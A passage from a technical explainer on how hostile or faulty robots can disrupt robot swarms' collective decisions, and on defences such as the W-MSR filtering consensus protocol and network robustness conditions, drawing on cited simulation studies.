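# Attacks on Collective Decisions in Robot Swarms: Consensus, Leaders, Task Allocation and Exploration

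## How robot swarms decide and where an attacker can interfere

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinates through local interactions, without a central controller. Swarms are inspired by ants, bees and fish, which do things in large groups that no single animal could. Engineers have proposed using them to clear landmines, search disaster areas, monitor the environment and farm, because many simple machines can cost less than one complicated machine and the group can keep working when a few of them break. *Security in Swarm Robotics* (Laing, Ng and colleagues, 2016) lists the five criteria in the usual working definition, which comes from the roboticist Erol Şahin: the robots act without direct human intervention, there are many of them, they belong to a few groups of identical machines, each is too weak or inefficient to do the job well alone, and each senses and communicates only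 locally.

The last criterion matters most for what follows. A swarm robot has very little information beyond what its own sensors detect and what nearby robots transmit. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) simulates small wheeled robots that exchange messages over 13 centimetres on a floor of 3.55 square metres, so one robot's messages cover about 1.5 per cent of the floor. Designers accept this restriction because a channel joining every robot to every other would clog as the swarm grew, and a central controller would be a single point of failure. Şahin allows a one-way global channel for loading a program onto the robots, but not for coordinating them afterwards.

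The military systems called swarms in 2026 fit this definition loosely, because a person still makes the main decisions. On 19 November the US Department of War announced progress on software, still in development, that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that linked drones in Ukraine exchange information and divide tasks even under jamming, while an operator confirms the target. They credit software from one company, Swarmer, with supporting more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. However, Fink and Westlake develop such systems themselves, and the missions that used the software were not necessarily flown by swarms. The Chinese electronics group CETC likewise says China is moving from small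 demonstrations to large-scale deployment, as Liang (2026) reported in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* for the state-run *Global Times*. Most of the evidence about attacks on swarm decisions comes from simulations and laboratory robots.

### Five decisions in one swarm

Robots in a swarm need to agree on decisions even though each has only local knowledge. For example, twenty robots on flooded ground might have to choose one of several sites for a supply depot and then carry crates there. If half of them take crates to one site and half to another, the swarm fails to build the single depot it needed, even if each robot acted sensibly on what it knew.

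The robots first estimate the share of dry ground at each site. Each robot crosses only a few strips of a site, so it combines its own reading with those of the robots it meets, and the estimates gradually move towards a common value. Zakir and colleagues use a simplified version of this task, in which robots wander over black and white tiles and must agree on the white share, which is 25 per cent. The swarm then has to agree on the best of n options from local, noisy observations, which researchers call the best-of-n problem. A robot back from a promising site promotes it to its neighbours. Some of them switch to that site and promote it in turn, until the swarm reaches consensus, meaning agreement on one value or one option.

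Most of the robots have still never been to the chosen site, so they follow a leader, a robot that knows the goal and influences the others more than they influence it. Once there, they divide the work. Some carry, some clear the path, and each picks its job based on what nearby robots announce about which tasks need doing and which robots are free. The swarm must also decide when to stop scouting, since it may miss a better site if it commits early but runs down its batteries if it keeps looking. One common rule is a quorum, the share of robots that must back an option before the decision takes effect.

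In each of these decisions, a robot acts on statements that it mostly cannot check, and other robots then treat its action as evidence. *The Detection Of Malicious Activities Within A Robotic Swarm* (Sargeant, 2019) illustrates the consequence with four robots in a row. Robot D is too far away to affect robot A directly, but it affects B and C, which both affect A, so whoever controls D also has some influence over A. Tracing such chains exactly soon becomes impractical. If each of ten robots has four two-valued attributes, the swarm has 16 to the tenth power possible states, about 1.1 trillion, and an eleventh robot multiplies that by sixteen. Sargeant therefore studied attacks by simulating them.

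### Honest, Byzantine and hostile robots

An honest robot follows the intended rules, but it can still report a wrong figure because its sensors may be noisy. Even without an attack, a swarm of only honest robots can do badly. When Zakir and colleagues clustered the white tiles instead of scattering them evenly, twelve honest robots finished a run with widely differing estimates.

A Byzantine robot is one that does not behave as intended, whether through fault or malice. The term comes from a puzzle in distributed computing in which Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, must agree on a plan by messenger. A hostile robot is a Byzantine robot that an adversary controls.

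Many designers see no need to distinguish faulty robots from malicious ones. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), which describes a system in which robots vote, calls both "Byzantine" and treats them alike in its design. This is reasonable up to a point, since a robot that always reports zero does the same damage whether its sensor has died or somebody has reprogrammed it. In the paper's experiments, however, some robots got stuck because of poor obstacle sensors or wheel actuators, and the experimenters treated these faults as temporary. They did not treat the attackers, robots they had programmed to abstain from voting or to block other robots' cameras, in the same way. A hostile robot can also be selective in a way that a broken radio is unlikely to be. Sargeant describes one that keeps its neighbours' trust by forwarding every message unchanged until a particular message arrives, which it alters.

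Until recently, most work on swarms assumed that no such robots would be present, and Zakir and colleagues still describe research on swarm security as in its infancy. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots that run on large AI models, recommends that designers expect compromised robots and false claims by default, because one robot's output becomes another robot's input.

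### Why encryption and signatures do not stop an insider

An attacker's position, outside or inside the swarm, matters as much as its actions. An outsider has none of the swarm's secrets, but it can eavesdrop, jam the radio, alter messages in transit, or send in a machine that poses as a member. An insider is a member that was hostile from the start or was captured, reprogrammed and sent back.

Swarm robots are rather exposed to capture because they often work out of their owner's sight. Designers also build swarms to keep working after losing members, so, as Sargeant points out, an adversary can remove a robot without disrupting the swarm and take time to examine the captured robot. Robots that have broken down may be even easier to collect.

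Cryptography stops outsiders from reading a swarm's messages, forging them or posing as members. Encryption scrambles a message so that only a robot with the right key can read it. A digital signature is a code attached to the message that lets the receiver check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it since. Neither tool stops jamming. Laing and colleagues note that cryptography cannot readily guarantee availability, which means that messages get through at all.

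The insider already has valid keys. Suppose robot 7 in the depot swarm has found site B under water but reports that it is 90 per cent dry. The message is properly encrypted and signed, so the receiver can verify that robot 7 sent it and that nobody altered it in transit. These checks cannot detect that the report is false.

Once the swarm has identified a lying robot, it can revoke the robot's keys and cut it off, but keys do not help to find the liar. The kind of identity robots need depends on the attacker. Against an outsider, they need only know that a sender belongs to the swarm. One key shared by all the robots would establish that, though a single captured robot would then expose all the traffic. Against an insider, the others must know which member is transmitting. Laing and colleagues discuss a rule from networks of cars, under which a vehicle believes a report only when enough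 different vehicles have sent it. Under such a rule, if robots had no individual identities, one of them could repeat its report until it reached the required number. A robot that could forge identities could do the same under many names, which is called a Sybil attack.

Robots can also influence each other without sending messages. They react to their neighbours' positions and movements. Some also communicate by leaving marks in their surroundings, as ants lay scent trails, a method biologists call stigmergy. Signing radio messages does not protect either of these channels.

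### Four points of manipulation

*Swarm attack* (Primiero, Tuci and colleagues, 2018) lists four things an adversary can manipulate: the goal, the behaviour, the environment and the communication. Sargeant's thesis uses nearly the same categories and gives examples.

Manipulating the goal means changing what a robot is trying to do. Sargeant imagines a swarm that looks for disaster survivors, in which each robot is either searching or returning to its release point. An attacker who can switch robots from searching to returning cripples the search without damaging any of them. Manipulating behaviour means exploiting a rule that a robot follows while pursuing its goal, without changing the goal itself. If robots keep a minimum distance from one another, hostile robots can move closer to make the honest ones back away, and can drive them off a site.

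An attacker can also change the environment by adding walls, ditches or other obstacles. In the depot example, an attacker might block the approach to the best site while the robots are scouting and clear it once they have settled elsewhere. This is hard for most defences to handle because every robot is honest and every message was true when sent. Finally, an attacker can manipulate communication by jamming it, sending false messages or altering real ones. If the robots follow scent trails, the attacker can also lay a false trail or wash away a real one.

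These points overlap. A false message about the depot manipulates communication, and if it sends a carrier back to scouting, it also changes that robot's goal. For collective decisions, communication matters most often because the robots decide largely by exchanging messages. Primiero and colleagues chose it for their simulated attack, in which the adversary modifies data passing between authorised members.

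### Familiar threats, different routes

In *Review of Potential Attacks on Robotic Swarms*, Sargeant and Tomlinson (2018) conclude that swarms face the same threats as traditional systems. Sargeant's thesis goes through the standard list, including denial of service, eavesdropping, masquerade and the modification of data in transit. According to the review, the types of attack and the attack vectors (the routes by which an adversary carries out a threat) are different, mainly because an attacker can alter the behaviour of the whole swarm by attacking individual robots. A swarm has no central server to break into, but the attacker does not need one, because the robots' ordinary interactions spread the effect.

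One of Sargeant's cases illustrates the argument. A swarm is searching for a target, and a hostile robot tries to send the search party to the wrong place. It can alter messages at a choke point, such as a bridge that all messages must cross. This ordinary tampering fails on open ground, because the true message travels around the hostile robot through its neighbours. A more effective attack is to announce a false location and make this information look better than the true information, for instance by presenting it as more recent. Because the honest robots are built to prefer better information, they adopt the false location, pass it on, and guide the search party there themselves.

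The claim of "no new threats" holds for the list of threats, though one entry fits badly. Authorisation violation, in which a user does more than his privileges allow, means little among robots of equal standing. Sargeant acknowledges this and adds that the threat may return once some robots become leaders, with special roles such as finding the path. One could object that the attack vectors are not so new either, since networks of mobile sensors also contain captured devices that send bad data. Laing and colleagues accept much of the resemblance, but they note that sensor networks collect readings and usually pass them to a more powerful device, whereas a swarm's collective behaviour emerges from what its members do to one another. A false reading that would only spoil a record in a sensor network can therefore also move robots in a swarm, and their movements then affect the rest.

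The same property makes attacks hard to recognise. Sargeant gives the example of a robot following a scent trail that suddenly stops short of the goal. An enemy may have removed the rest of the trail, or rain may have washed it away.

### No decision, a slow decision, a wrong decision

An attacker can prevent a collective decision, delay it or make it wrong. The swarm may never decide, because support stays divided or no option reaches the quorum. Zakir and colleagues call this a consensus deadlock and compare it to denial of service. When a decision is delayed, the swarm settles on an acceptable option, but later than it would have without the attacker. Sargeant notes that some attackers need only delay a swarm. When a decision is wrong, the swarm agrees on a worse option than the best available, or on a value away from the true one. In distributed computing, the property that a system does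 not reach a bad result is called safety. The property that it eventually reaches a result is called liveness, and this is what the robots that abstain in *Swarm Oracle* attack.

In 2013 simulations cited by Laing and colleagues, Berghmans and Deckers tried six attacks on a swarm exploring together and found that adversaries could slow or halt the exploration.

In experiments, a swarm that is still deciding when its batteries run out or the experimenter ends the run counts as having made no decision, so the number of deadlocks depends partly on the length of the run. Honest robots with noisy sensors also make mistakes, so the harm done by an attack is the difference between the same swarm's performance with and without it.

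A defence against one harm can also make another easier to cause. Suppose that five of the twenty depot robots are hostile (the numbers are again invented). With a quorum of 80 per cent, a site needs sixteen backers, so if the five stay silent, the fifteen honest robots can never reach a decision, even when they all agree. Lowering the quorum to 60 per cent, or twelve robots, lets the honest robots decide without the other five. But if the five back a bad site, only seven honest robots need to misjudge it for the swarm to choose it, compared with eleven under the higher quorum.

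## Whether large numbers protect a swarm from faults and malice

Swarms are usually expected to survive trouble because they have robots to spare. On this view, the robots are interchangeable, so none is essential. They fail independently, so many are unlikely to fail at once. A failed robot falls silent, so the others lose only its labour. Winfield and Nembrini (2006) accept much of this reasoning in *Safety in Numbers*. They write that swarms are fault tolerant without extra design effort, whereas designers of conventional distributed systems have to work for fault tolerance. They also complain that researchers assert the robustness of swarms more often than they support it with analysis.

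### The arithmetic of spare robots

Reliability engineers call a system k-out-of-n if it works as long as at least k of its n parts work. If each robot is sound with probability p, and the robots fail independently, the swarm works with probability

R = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i robots out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly i robots are sound.

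In an illustrative swarm of ten robots, each robot works with probability 0.9 and the task needs five working robots. The swarm fails if six or more robots are faulty. The probability of exactly six faulty robots is 210 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.00014, and the cases of seven to ten add less than 0.00001. The swarm therefore succeeds with probability 0.99985, compared with 0.9 for a single robot.

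If one bad robot can spoil the decision, as a robot that never changes its value can spoil an average, then all ten must be sound, and the probability falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With a hundred robots it is about 0.00003. Adding robots lowers the probability in this case because each one might be bad. The right value of k for a collective decision depends on how a bad robot affects the others, so it can't be determined from the formula alone.

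### Identical robots with shared weaknesses

Even among robots of the same design, some matter more than others because of their positions. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, simulated swarms of five, ten and twenty wheeled robots fetching resources across an arena ten metres square. In one version, the robots had no satellite positioning and located themselves through a chain of neighbours leading back to their base. A robot that lost its connection to the chain stopped moving, so the robots in the middle of a chain mattered more than the one at its end. Five robots were generally too few, because they stretched to the limit of their communication range and got stuck. In another layout, the robots had to use corridors two metres wide, which a few shut-down robots could block for all the rest.

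The formula also keeps p fixed as n grows. But a designer who wants more robots often has to make them smaller, and smaller robots may break more often. *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) models this with a failure rate that rises with group size. In simulations with the steeper of two such rates, a single robot overtook groups of every size at covering an area. However, the model assumes that a lone robot never fails, which gives it a large advantage.

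The assumption that robots fail independently is even harder to defend. On 14 July 2023 an operator in Melbourne launched 500 display drones and lost 427 of them in the harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found, in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, that the wind over the show area was more than twice the drones' limit of 29 kilometres an hour. The drones drifted out of position, some collided, and failsafe modes brought most of them down onto the water. They flew programmed routes and made no decisions together, so the accident is not evidence about collective decisions. But it does show that large numbers gave little protection against wind, because all the drones had the same wind limit.

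Software is another shared weakness. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes a flaw that could let an attacker run commands with full privileges on several models of Unitree walking robots, all of which use firmware derived from the same code. Giving robots identical hardware and software makes them interchangeable, but it also makes their failures less independent.

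### Broken robots that keep transmitting

Winfield and Nembrini studied a swarm that finds a beacon and surrounds it, using only radio contact to stay together. Each robot regularly broadcasts its identity and a list of its neighbours. If it loses contact with a neighbour, and too few of its other neighbours can still hear that robot, it turns round to avoid leaving the swarm. Winfield and Nembrini considered six kinds of failure, from dead motors to a total loss of power, and judged how each would affect five group behaviours if it occurred in fewer than about 5 per cent of the robots.

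Of the thirty combinations, fifteen had no effect and nine had minor ones. The six serious cases all involved a robot that could not travel but might still be broadcasting. If it is, its neighbours keep treating it as a member and turn back when they should leave it behind, so it anchors the swarm. A robot that has lost all power does the least harm, because the others drive around it. The ratings are qualitative, but they indicate that designers are most likely to be misled by assuming that a failed robot falls silent.

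To estimate how swarm size affects reliability, Winfield and Nembrini tried a formula in which the swarm fails if any robot becomes an anchor or if all the robots die. With N robots, a probability a of becoming an anchor and a probability d of dying, the reliability is (1 − a)ᴺ − dᴺ. Even when a is only 0.001 and d is 0.1, reliability peaks between three and four robots and falls to 0.90 at a hundred. They rightly caution against relying too heavily on this result, since in some of their simulations the swarm pulled free of its anchor.

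Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the effect on ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots, moving towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect only whether the beacon's light reached it. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow, and this difference pushed the group towards the beacon. The swarm needed at least five robots to move this way, so it was a 5-out-of-10 system. If a robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, a figure from earlier research on other robots, the formula predicts that the swarm's reliability will drop quickly after about 100 minutes. By then the swarm would have travelled about twelve metres.

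They then made robots fail on purpose and timed how long the rest took to get clear of them, with ten runs for each condition. The baseline is the time the swarm would need to leave a failed robot behind if the failure did not slow the swarm.

| Condition | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
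| One robot with dead motors, still signalling | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors, still signalling | 1,279 seconds; the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

Times varied a lot between runs, so the 59 seconds added by one dead robot could be chance, but the 551 seconds added by one robot with dead motors are much harder to explain that way. That robot's infrared emitters kept flashing, so healthy robots kept steering towards it as they would towards any other member of the swarm. When two robots failed this way, up to three healthy ones stayed behind with them, even in successful runs.

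Bjerknes and Winfield calculated that a larger swarm would cope worse. The swarm's width, and so the distance it must travel to get clear, grows with the square root of the number of robots, while its speed falls by the same factor. The time to get clear therefore grows in direct proportion to the number of robots, at 87.9 seconds per robot. Forty robots would need 3,516 seconds, almost an hour, and each has about an 11.5 per cent chance of failing in that time, so between four and five would fail on average. Bjerknes and Winfield estimate that a swarm can recover if no more than a tenth of its robots fail, here four, so they put the reliability of a forty-robot swarm at only 0.5. If robots lasted 24 hours instead of eight, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 could have 70 robots instead of 20.

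Bjerknes and Winfield based their forecast for forty robots on trials with ten, and they treated every failure as the worst kind. They concede that the true reliability may be somewhat higher or lower, but argue that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that swarms are robust by default, which seems fair. Their result depends on robots that must stay together and cannot recognise a broken neighbour, so it does not show that every swarm becomes less reliable as it grows.

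### How malice differs from a fault

A hostile robot can imitate any of these faults and choose when to do so. By Bjerknes and Winfield's figures, after one of the ten e-pucks loses its motors, the chance that another robot fails by accident within the next 879 seconds is about 24 per cent. An adversary who controls two robots can stop both together every time, and can wait until they are in a narrow passage.

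Hostile robots can also coordinate. In *RoboRebound*, Gandhi, Cai and colleagues (2025) simulated a flock of 125 robots travelling to a destination among obstacles. Ten compromised robots impersonated other members of the flock and falsely reported that those members were between the honest robots and the destination. The honest robots held back to avoid collisions, and the effect spread through neighbours to robots out of contact with the attackers. Ten robots with broken radios would be unlikely to produce such consistent false reports. This was one illustrative simulation, but Gandhi and colleagues also surveyed 34 published coordination protocols and found that false reports could mislead the group in every one.

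In *An Investigation of Byzantine Threats in Multi-Robot Systems*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the clearest comparison of a fault with an attack. They took five common multi-robot tasks built on the Robot Operating System, a widely used open-source platform, and assumed that an attacker controlled one robot. To find attacks, they repeatedly altered or withheld that robot's messages in a simulator and recorded when the group broke a requirement such as finishing on time. They then compared the attacks with an idle robot, which took no tasks and sent no messages.

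In one task, a central station sent robots to a series of locations, giving each job to the nearest free robot. A compromised robot that stayed idle lengthened the mission by 26.1 per cent in a group of three, 23.0 per cent in a group of four and 11.5 per cent in a group of five. Redundancy therefore reduced the harm from idling. When the robot instead lied about its position, the station gave it every job and it did none of them, so the mission never finished, whatever the size of the group.

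The outcome depended heavily on how the group shared out work. In a mapping task, the station offered several areas at once and let each robot hold only one, so the attacker could not take them all. The attacker still lengthened the mission by 55.5 per cent with three robots and 30.8 per cent with five, while an idle robot lengthened it by 18.2 and 4.2 per cent. Adding robots therefore reduced this damage, but it did not help when the attacker sent the station a false map. Forty seconds into a run with three robots, the accuracy of the shared map dropped almost to zero and never recovered.

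Deng and colleagues also simulated ten to twenty very small robots forming a line. Even an idle robot distorted the line, because the others positioned themselves relative to it, much as the e-pucks followed their broken neighbour. A compromised robot that changed the instructions it relayed did more damage. With three real robots in a maze, the false positions again stopped the location task completely, and the equivalent attack made the mapping task take 27.7 per cent longer. Most of these groups were much smaller than a swarm, and two of the five tasks relied on a central station, so the results are better evidence of what one false member can do than of how the damage changes as a swarm grows.

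Unlike a faulty robot, a hostile one can also change its behaviour to evade a defence. Deng and colleagues suggest checking whether a robot could have travelled between two reported positions at its top speed, but warn that an attacker who knows the rule can report false positions that satisfy it. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers left and reports a strong wind from the right, so that its movement looks like an honest correction.

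All of this assumes that an attacker can take control of a robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) records flaws that could give an attacker near a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, complete control of it without a password. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Olivier Laflamme, the researcher who found the flaws, says that one compromised G1 could pass the attack to the next, though he tested this on only two robots. Unitree has since released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack. The case makes it realistic to assume that an attacker could control a robot inside a swarm, although the G1 is not a swarm robot.

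### When a larger swarm is safer

Large numbers do help when the decision rule tolerates a fixed share of bad robots. The voting system in *Swarm Oracle* tolerates 4 faulty robots out of 12, or 16 out of 48. If each robot is faulty with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the smaller swarm exceeds its limit about once in 230 cases and the larger about once in 500,000. To exceed the limit, an adversary would have to control 5 robots in the smaller swarm and 17 in the larger. Controlling 17 is much harder if each robot has to be captured separately, but perhaps not if all 48 run the same flawed software.

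Accidental faults also use up the margin meant for attackers. *Swarm Oracle* reports that with four attackers among the twelve robots, a single unintentional fault in another robot can delay agreement, or make it wrong if the faulty observation matches what the attackers claim. The number of Byzantine robots that a defence is meant to tolerate, usually written F, must therefore be high enough to cover both the robots an adversary might control and those that will break down anyway.

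## Agreement by averaging and the robot that will not change its value

The depot robots' first job was to agree on a number, the share of dry ground at each site. Robots usually do this with the linear consensus protocol, in which each robot repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours' values. If xᵢ(t) is robot i's value in round t, then

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(t), summed over robot i and its neighbours,

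where wᵢⱼ is the weight that robot i gives to robot j. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A robot with four neighbours and equal weights, for example, gives each of the five values a weight of one fifth.

The protocol needs only simple arithmetic and the neighbours' latest values. Honest robots using it end up agreeing if the links between them stay the same and at least one robot's value can reach all the others, directly or through other robots.

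### How one robot captures the average

A hostile robot can exploit the protocol by sending the same value in every round and ignoring what it receives. Honest robots that receive this value shift their own values towards it, and their neighbours then follow. The averages keep changing as long as any honest robot holds a different value, so the honest robots can settle only on the hostile robot's value.

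Suppose five robots all communicate with one another and give equal weight to all five values (the numbers in this example and its variations are invented). Four honest robots estimate that 20, 22, 24 and 26 per cent of a site is dry, while the hostile robot always reports 100. In the first round, every honest robot computes the same average, 192/5 = 38.4. The next two rounds bring them to 50.7 and 60.6. The gap between the honest average and 100 starts at 77 and shrinks by a fifth each round, so after twenty rounds it is less than 1 and the robots agree that a mostly flooded site is almost completely dry.

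The hostile robot does more damage by refusing to update than by starting with a false number. If the fifth robot started at 100 by mistake but then averaged like the others, all five would settle at 38.4. Adding honest robots only delays their convergence on the hostile robot's value. With 99 honest robots and one hostile one, the gap shrinks by 1 per cent a round and takes about 69 rounds to halve, compared with about three in the group of five. Designers sometimes use the same effect deliberately by giving a swarm a leader that does not average.

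### Discarding the highest and lowest values

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a modified protocol called Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR). The designer first chooses F, the number of Byzantine robots to tolerate. In each round, a robot takes its neighbours' values that are strictly above its own and discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the values below its own, discarding up to F of the smallest. It then averages its own value with those that remain.

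With F = 1, the first round of the example goes as follows.

| Robot's value | Values it discards | Values it averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 20, 22, 24, 26 | 23 |
| 22 | 100 and 20 | 22, 24, 26 | 24 |
| 24 | 100 and 20 | 22, 24, 26 | 24 |
| 26 | 100 and 20 | 22, 24, 26 | 24 |

In the second round the first robot moves to 23.75 and the others stay at 24, where the swarm settles.

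The filter keeps honest robots within the range of their starting values as long as none of them has more than F Byzantine neighbours. Any value above the highest honest value comes from a Byzantine robot. An honest robot receives at most F such values, so the filter removes them all, and it removes values below the lowest honest value for the same reason. This holds for any network layout.

However, the swarm misses the honest mean of 23 because three robots discard the honest reading of 20 along with the false one. The attacker can choose the direction of the error. If it reported 0 instead of 100, the swarm would settle at 22. It could also send a believable value, such as a constant 26, which would bring the swarm to about 24.2. In a simulated network of fourteen nodes, LeBlanc and colleagues found that one malicious node could drive the others far outside their starting range under linear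 consensus but not under W-MSR. They add that the node could still steer the group within that range.

LeBlanc and colleagues consider this acceptable because honest measurements of the same quantity should lie close together, so any value among them is a reasonable estimate. This argument is weaker when honest readings vary a lot. On a floor with clustered white tiles, one honest robot may see only black and another only white, so the range of honest readings covers every possible value.

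### How robust the network must be

Staying within the range does not guarantee agreement, because the filter also discards honest values. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots in two groups of four. Each robot hears from the other three in its group and from two in the other group. Suppose F = 2, every robot in one group holds 20, and every robot in the other holds 26. Each robot receives two values that differ from its own, discards both, and so never changes its value. The two groups never agree, even though no robot is hostile and each hears from five of the seven others.

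Earlier work measured a network by its connectivity, roughly the fewest robots whose removal would split it. In this example the connectivity is five, or 2F + 1, which is enough to withstand two hostile robots if the honest ones know the network's layout and can compare messages that arrive by separate routes. Robots using W-MSR know only their neighbours, so LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a different measure, network robustness.

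In plain words, a network is robust if no two groups of robots can both shut out the rest. However one picks the two groups, at least one must contain a robot that hears directly from enough robots outside its own group. The exact definitions are:

- A set of robots is r-reachable if at least one robot in it has at least r neighbours outside the set.
- A network is r-robust if, for every pair of non-empty sets with no robot in common, at least one set is r-reachable.
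- A network is (r, s)-robust if, for every such pair, either all the robots in one of the sets have at least r neighbours outside their own set, or at least s robots in the two sets together do.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which honest robots using W-MSR agree on a value within the range of their starting values, whatever those are. It assumes fixed links, synchronised rounds and weights that never fall below some positive minimum. The required robustness depends on where the Byzantine robots are and on whether they can send different values to different neighbours.

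| Byzantine robots | Condition on the network |
|---|---|
| At most F in the swarm, each sending one value to all its neighbours | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust; necessary and sufficient |
| At most F among any honest robot's neighbours, each sending one value to all its neighbours | (2F + 1)-robust is sufficient; (F + 1)-robust is necessary |
| At most F in the swarm, able to send different values to different neighbours | The network of honest robots alone is (F + 1)-robust; necessary and sufficient |

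To see why the number is 2F + 1, suppose the honest robots have split into a high group and a low group, and a robot in the high group hears from 2F + 1 robots outside it. The filter removes at most F of their lower values. Of the F + 1 or more that remain, at most F come from Byzantine robots, so at least one honest outside value enters the average and pulls the robot's value down, which prevents the groups from staying apart forever.

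The five robots in the worked example are all in contact, which makes their network both 3-robust and (3, 3)-robust. It can therefore withstand two hostile robots that broadcast, but only one that sends different values to different neighbours. Suppose that only three robots are honest, at 20, 22 and 24, and that F = 2. If both hostile robots broadcast 100, the honest robots discard it and converge on 24. But if both hostile robots send each honest robot its own value, the robot at 20 discards 22 and 24, the robot at 24 discards 20 and 22, and the robot at 22 discards 20 and 24, so none of them changes its value. LeBlanc and colleagues reserve the word "Byzantine" for hostile robots that can send different values to different neighbours, and call those that can only broadcast "malicious".

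The links can change over time, as long as the network repeatedly meets a suitable condition and the gaps between those times stay bounded. When LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links at random in nine of every ten rounds, W-MSR still brought the honest nodes to agreement, but more slowly.

Checking whether a network is robust enough is much harder. The definition covers every pair of non-overlapping groups of robots, and twenty robots form about 1.7 billion such pairs. No efficient general method is known.

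### Choosing F

The designer has to set F without knowing how many robots will turn hostile, and the filter fails if F is too low. If the original example has a second hostile robot at 100 and F stays at 1, each honest robot discards one 100 but includes the other in its average. The four honest robots' values move to 38.4, 43, 43 and 43 in the first round and continue towards 100.

A high F can prevent agreement. The eight robots in two groups deadlock with F = 2, but they agree with F = 1 because each keeps one value from the other group. A higher F also requires more robots, because a network can be (2F + 1)-robust only if it has at least 4F + 1 members, or 9 for F = 2 and 21 for F = 5.

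### Keeping moving robots close enough

Moving robots constantly gain and lose neighbours. In *Resilient Flocking for Mobile Robot Teams*, Saulnier, Saldaña and colleagues (2017) made robots that had to agree on a direction of travel control their positions so that W-MSR would keep working. The method uses the algebraic connectivity λ₂, a number computed from the table of links, in place of robustness itself. λ₂ is zero when the network is in separate pieces and grows as the robots become more densely linked. They showed that a network's robustness is always at least λ₂/2, rounded up, so keeping λ₂ above 4F guarantees (2F + 1)-robustness.

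Below this threshold, the robots move closer together. Just above it, they travel in the agreed direction while correcting their positions to strengthen the network, and well above it they only travel. Saulnier and colleagues simulated twenty robots, placing the hostile ones near the centre, where they had the most influence. With F = 2 and two robots sending constant false headings, the honest robots drew together and then agreed on a heading within the range of their original headings. With F = 1, they also withstood one robot whose false heading kept swinging back and forth.

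Two further simulations each removed one part of the defence. When the robots stayed close together but used linear consensus, they turned to the hostile robot's heading. They did the same when they used W-MSR but kept λ₂ above 2 instead of 4. The filter still kept their headings within the original range, so the hostile robot could only turn them to a heading in that range. These are single illustrative runs, but they agree with the theory that the filter and the dense network are both necessary.

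The weakness of using λ₂ is that it depends on the whole network. To calculate it, the robots need either an outside observer or honest reports of one another's positions, and a hostile robot can falsify these reports. Lee and Panagou (2025) removed this dependence in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*. They proved that W-MSR works if every honest robot always has at least F + ⌊n/2⌋ neighbours, where n is the size of the swarm. Each robot can check this condition by counting its own neighbours, so it no longer needs to know about the whole network.

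Lee and Panagou tested this on eleven simulated robots, two of them hostile, so each honest robot needed seven neighbours. The robots had orders to leave in four different directions, which would have broken up the network. The hostile robots sent random values and, in two of the three scenarios, also lied about how well connected they were. In every scenario, the honest robots stopped spreading out in time to keep the network together, and they reached agreement. When the hostile robots claimed to have too few links, the others stayed closer to them and the swarm became more compact. An attacker could therefore restrict the swarm's movement without corrupting its decision. The proof assumes that hostile robots move as instructed and misstate their connectivity by a constant amount.

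Both methods give up much of what makes a swarm useful. Under Lee and Panagou's rule, each honest robot in a swarm of twenty needs twelve neighbours when F = 2. Most of the swarm must therefore stay within radio range of every honest robot, which robots searching a large area cannot do.

Several other proposals try to reduce the demands that robustness places on the network. *Modular Robot Formation and Routing for Resilient Consensus* also starts from the problem that robustness requires a large radio range. It sends robots round closed loops so that they meet regularly instead of staying in contact. *Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries* (2025) lets robots relay values over several hops, which makes the network more robust without adding links. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) allows for networks that are too sparse to be robust and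 guarantees only partial agreement with the leader.

In the related problem of gathering, robots must meet at one point instead of agreeing on a number. *Byzantine Resilience of Robot Gathering under Round-Robin Scheduling* (2026) considers robots that take turns moving. Earlier guarantees for this setting covered a single Byzantine robot, and the new result covers a number that grows with the swarm. It is still an open question whether the swarm can withstand a constant fraction of Byzantine robots, such as a tenth at any swarm size.

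In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) present a method that needs neither F nor a dense network. Their robots judge a sender by physical features of its radio signal, such as its direction, rather than by the value it reports. Each transmission gets a score between 0 and 1, and a score above one half suggests an honest sender. For each neighbour, a robot adds up how far the scores lie above or below one half, and it includes that neighbour's value in its average only if the total is not negative.

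A few scores can easily mislead, so each robot at first relies partly on its own starting value:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λₜ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λₜ) · Σ wᵢⱼ(t) · xⱼ(t).

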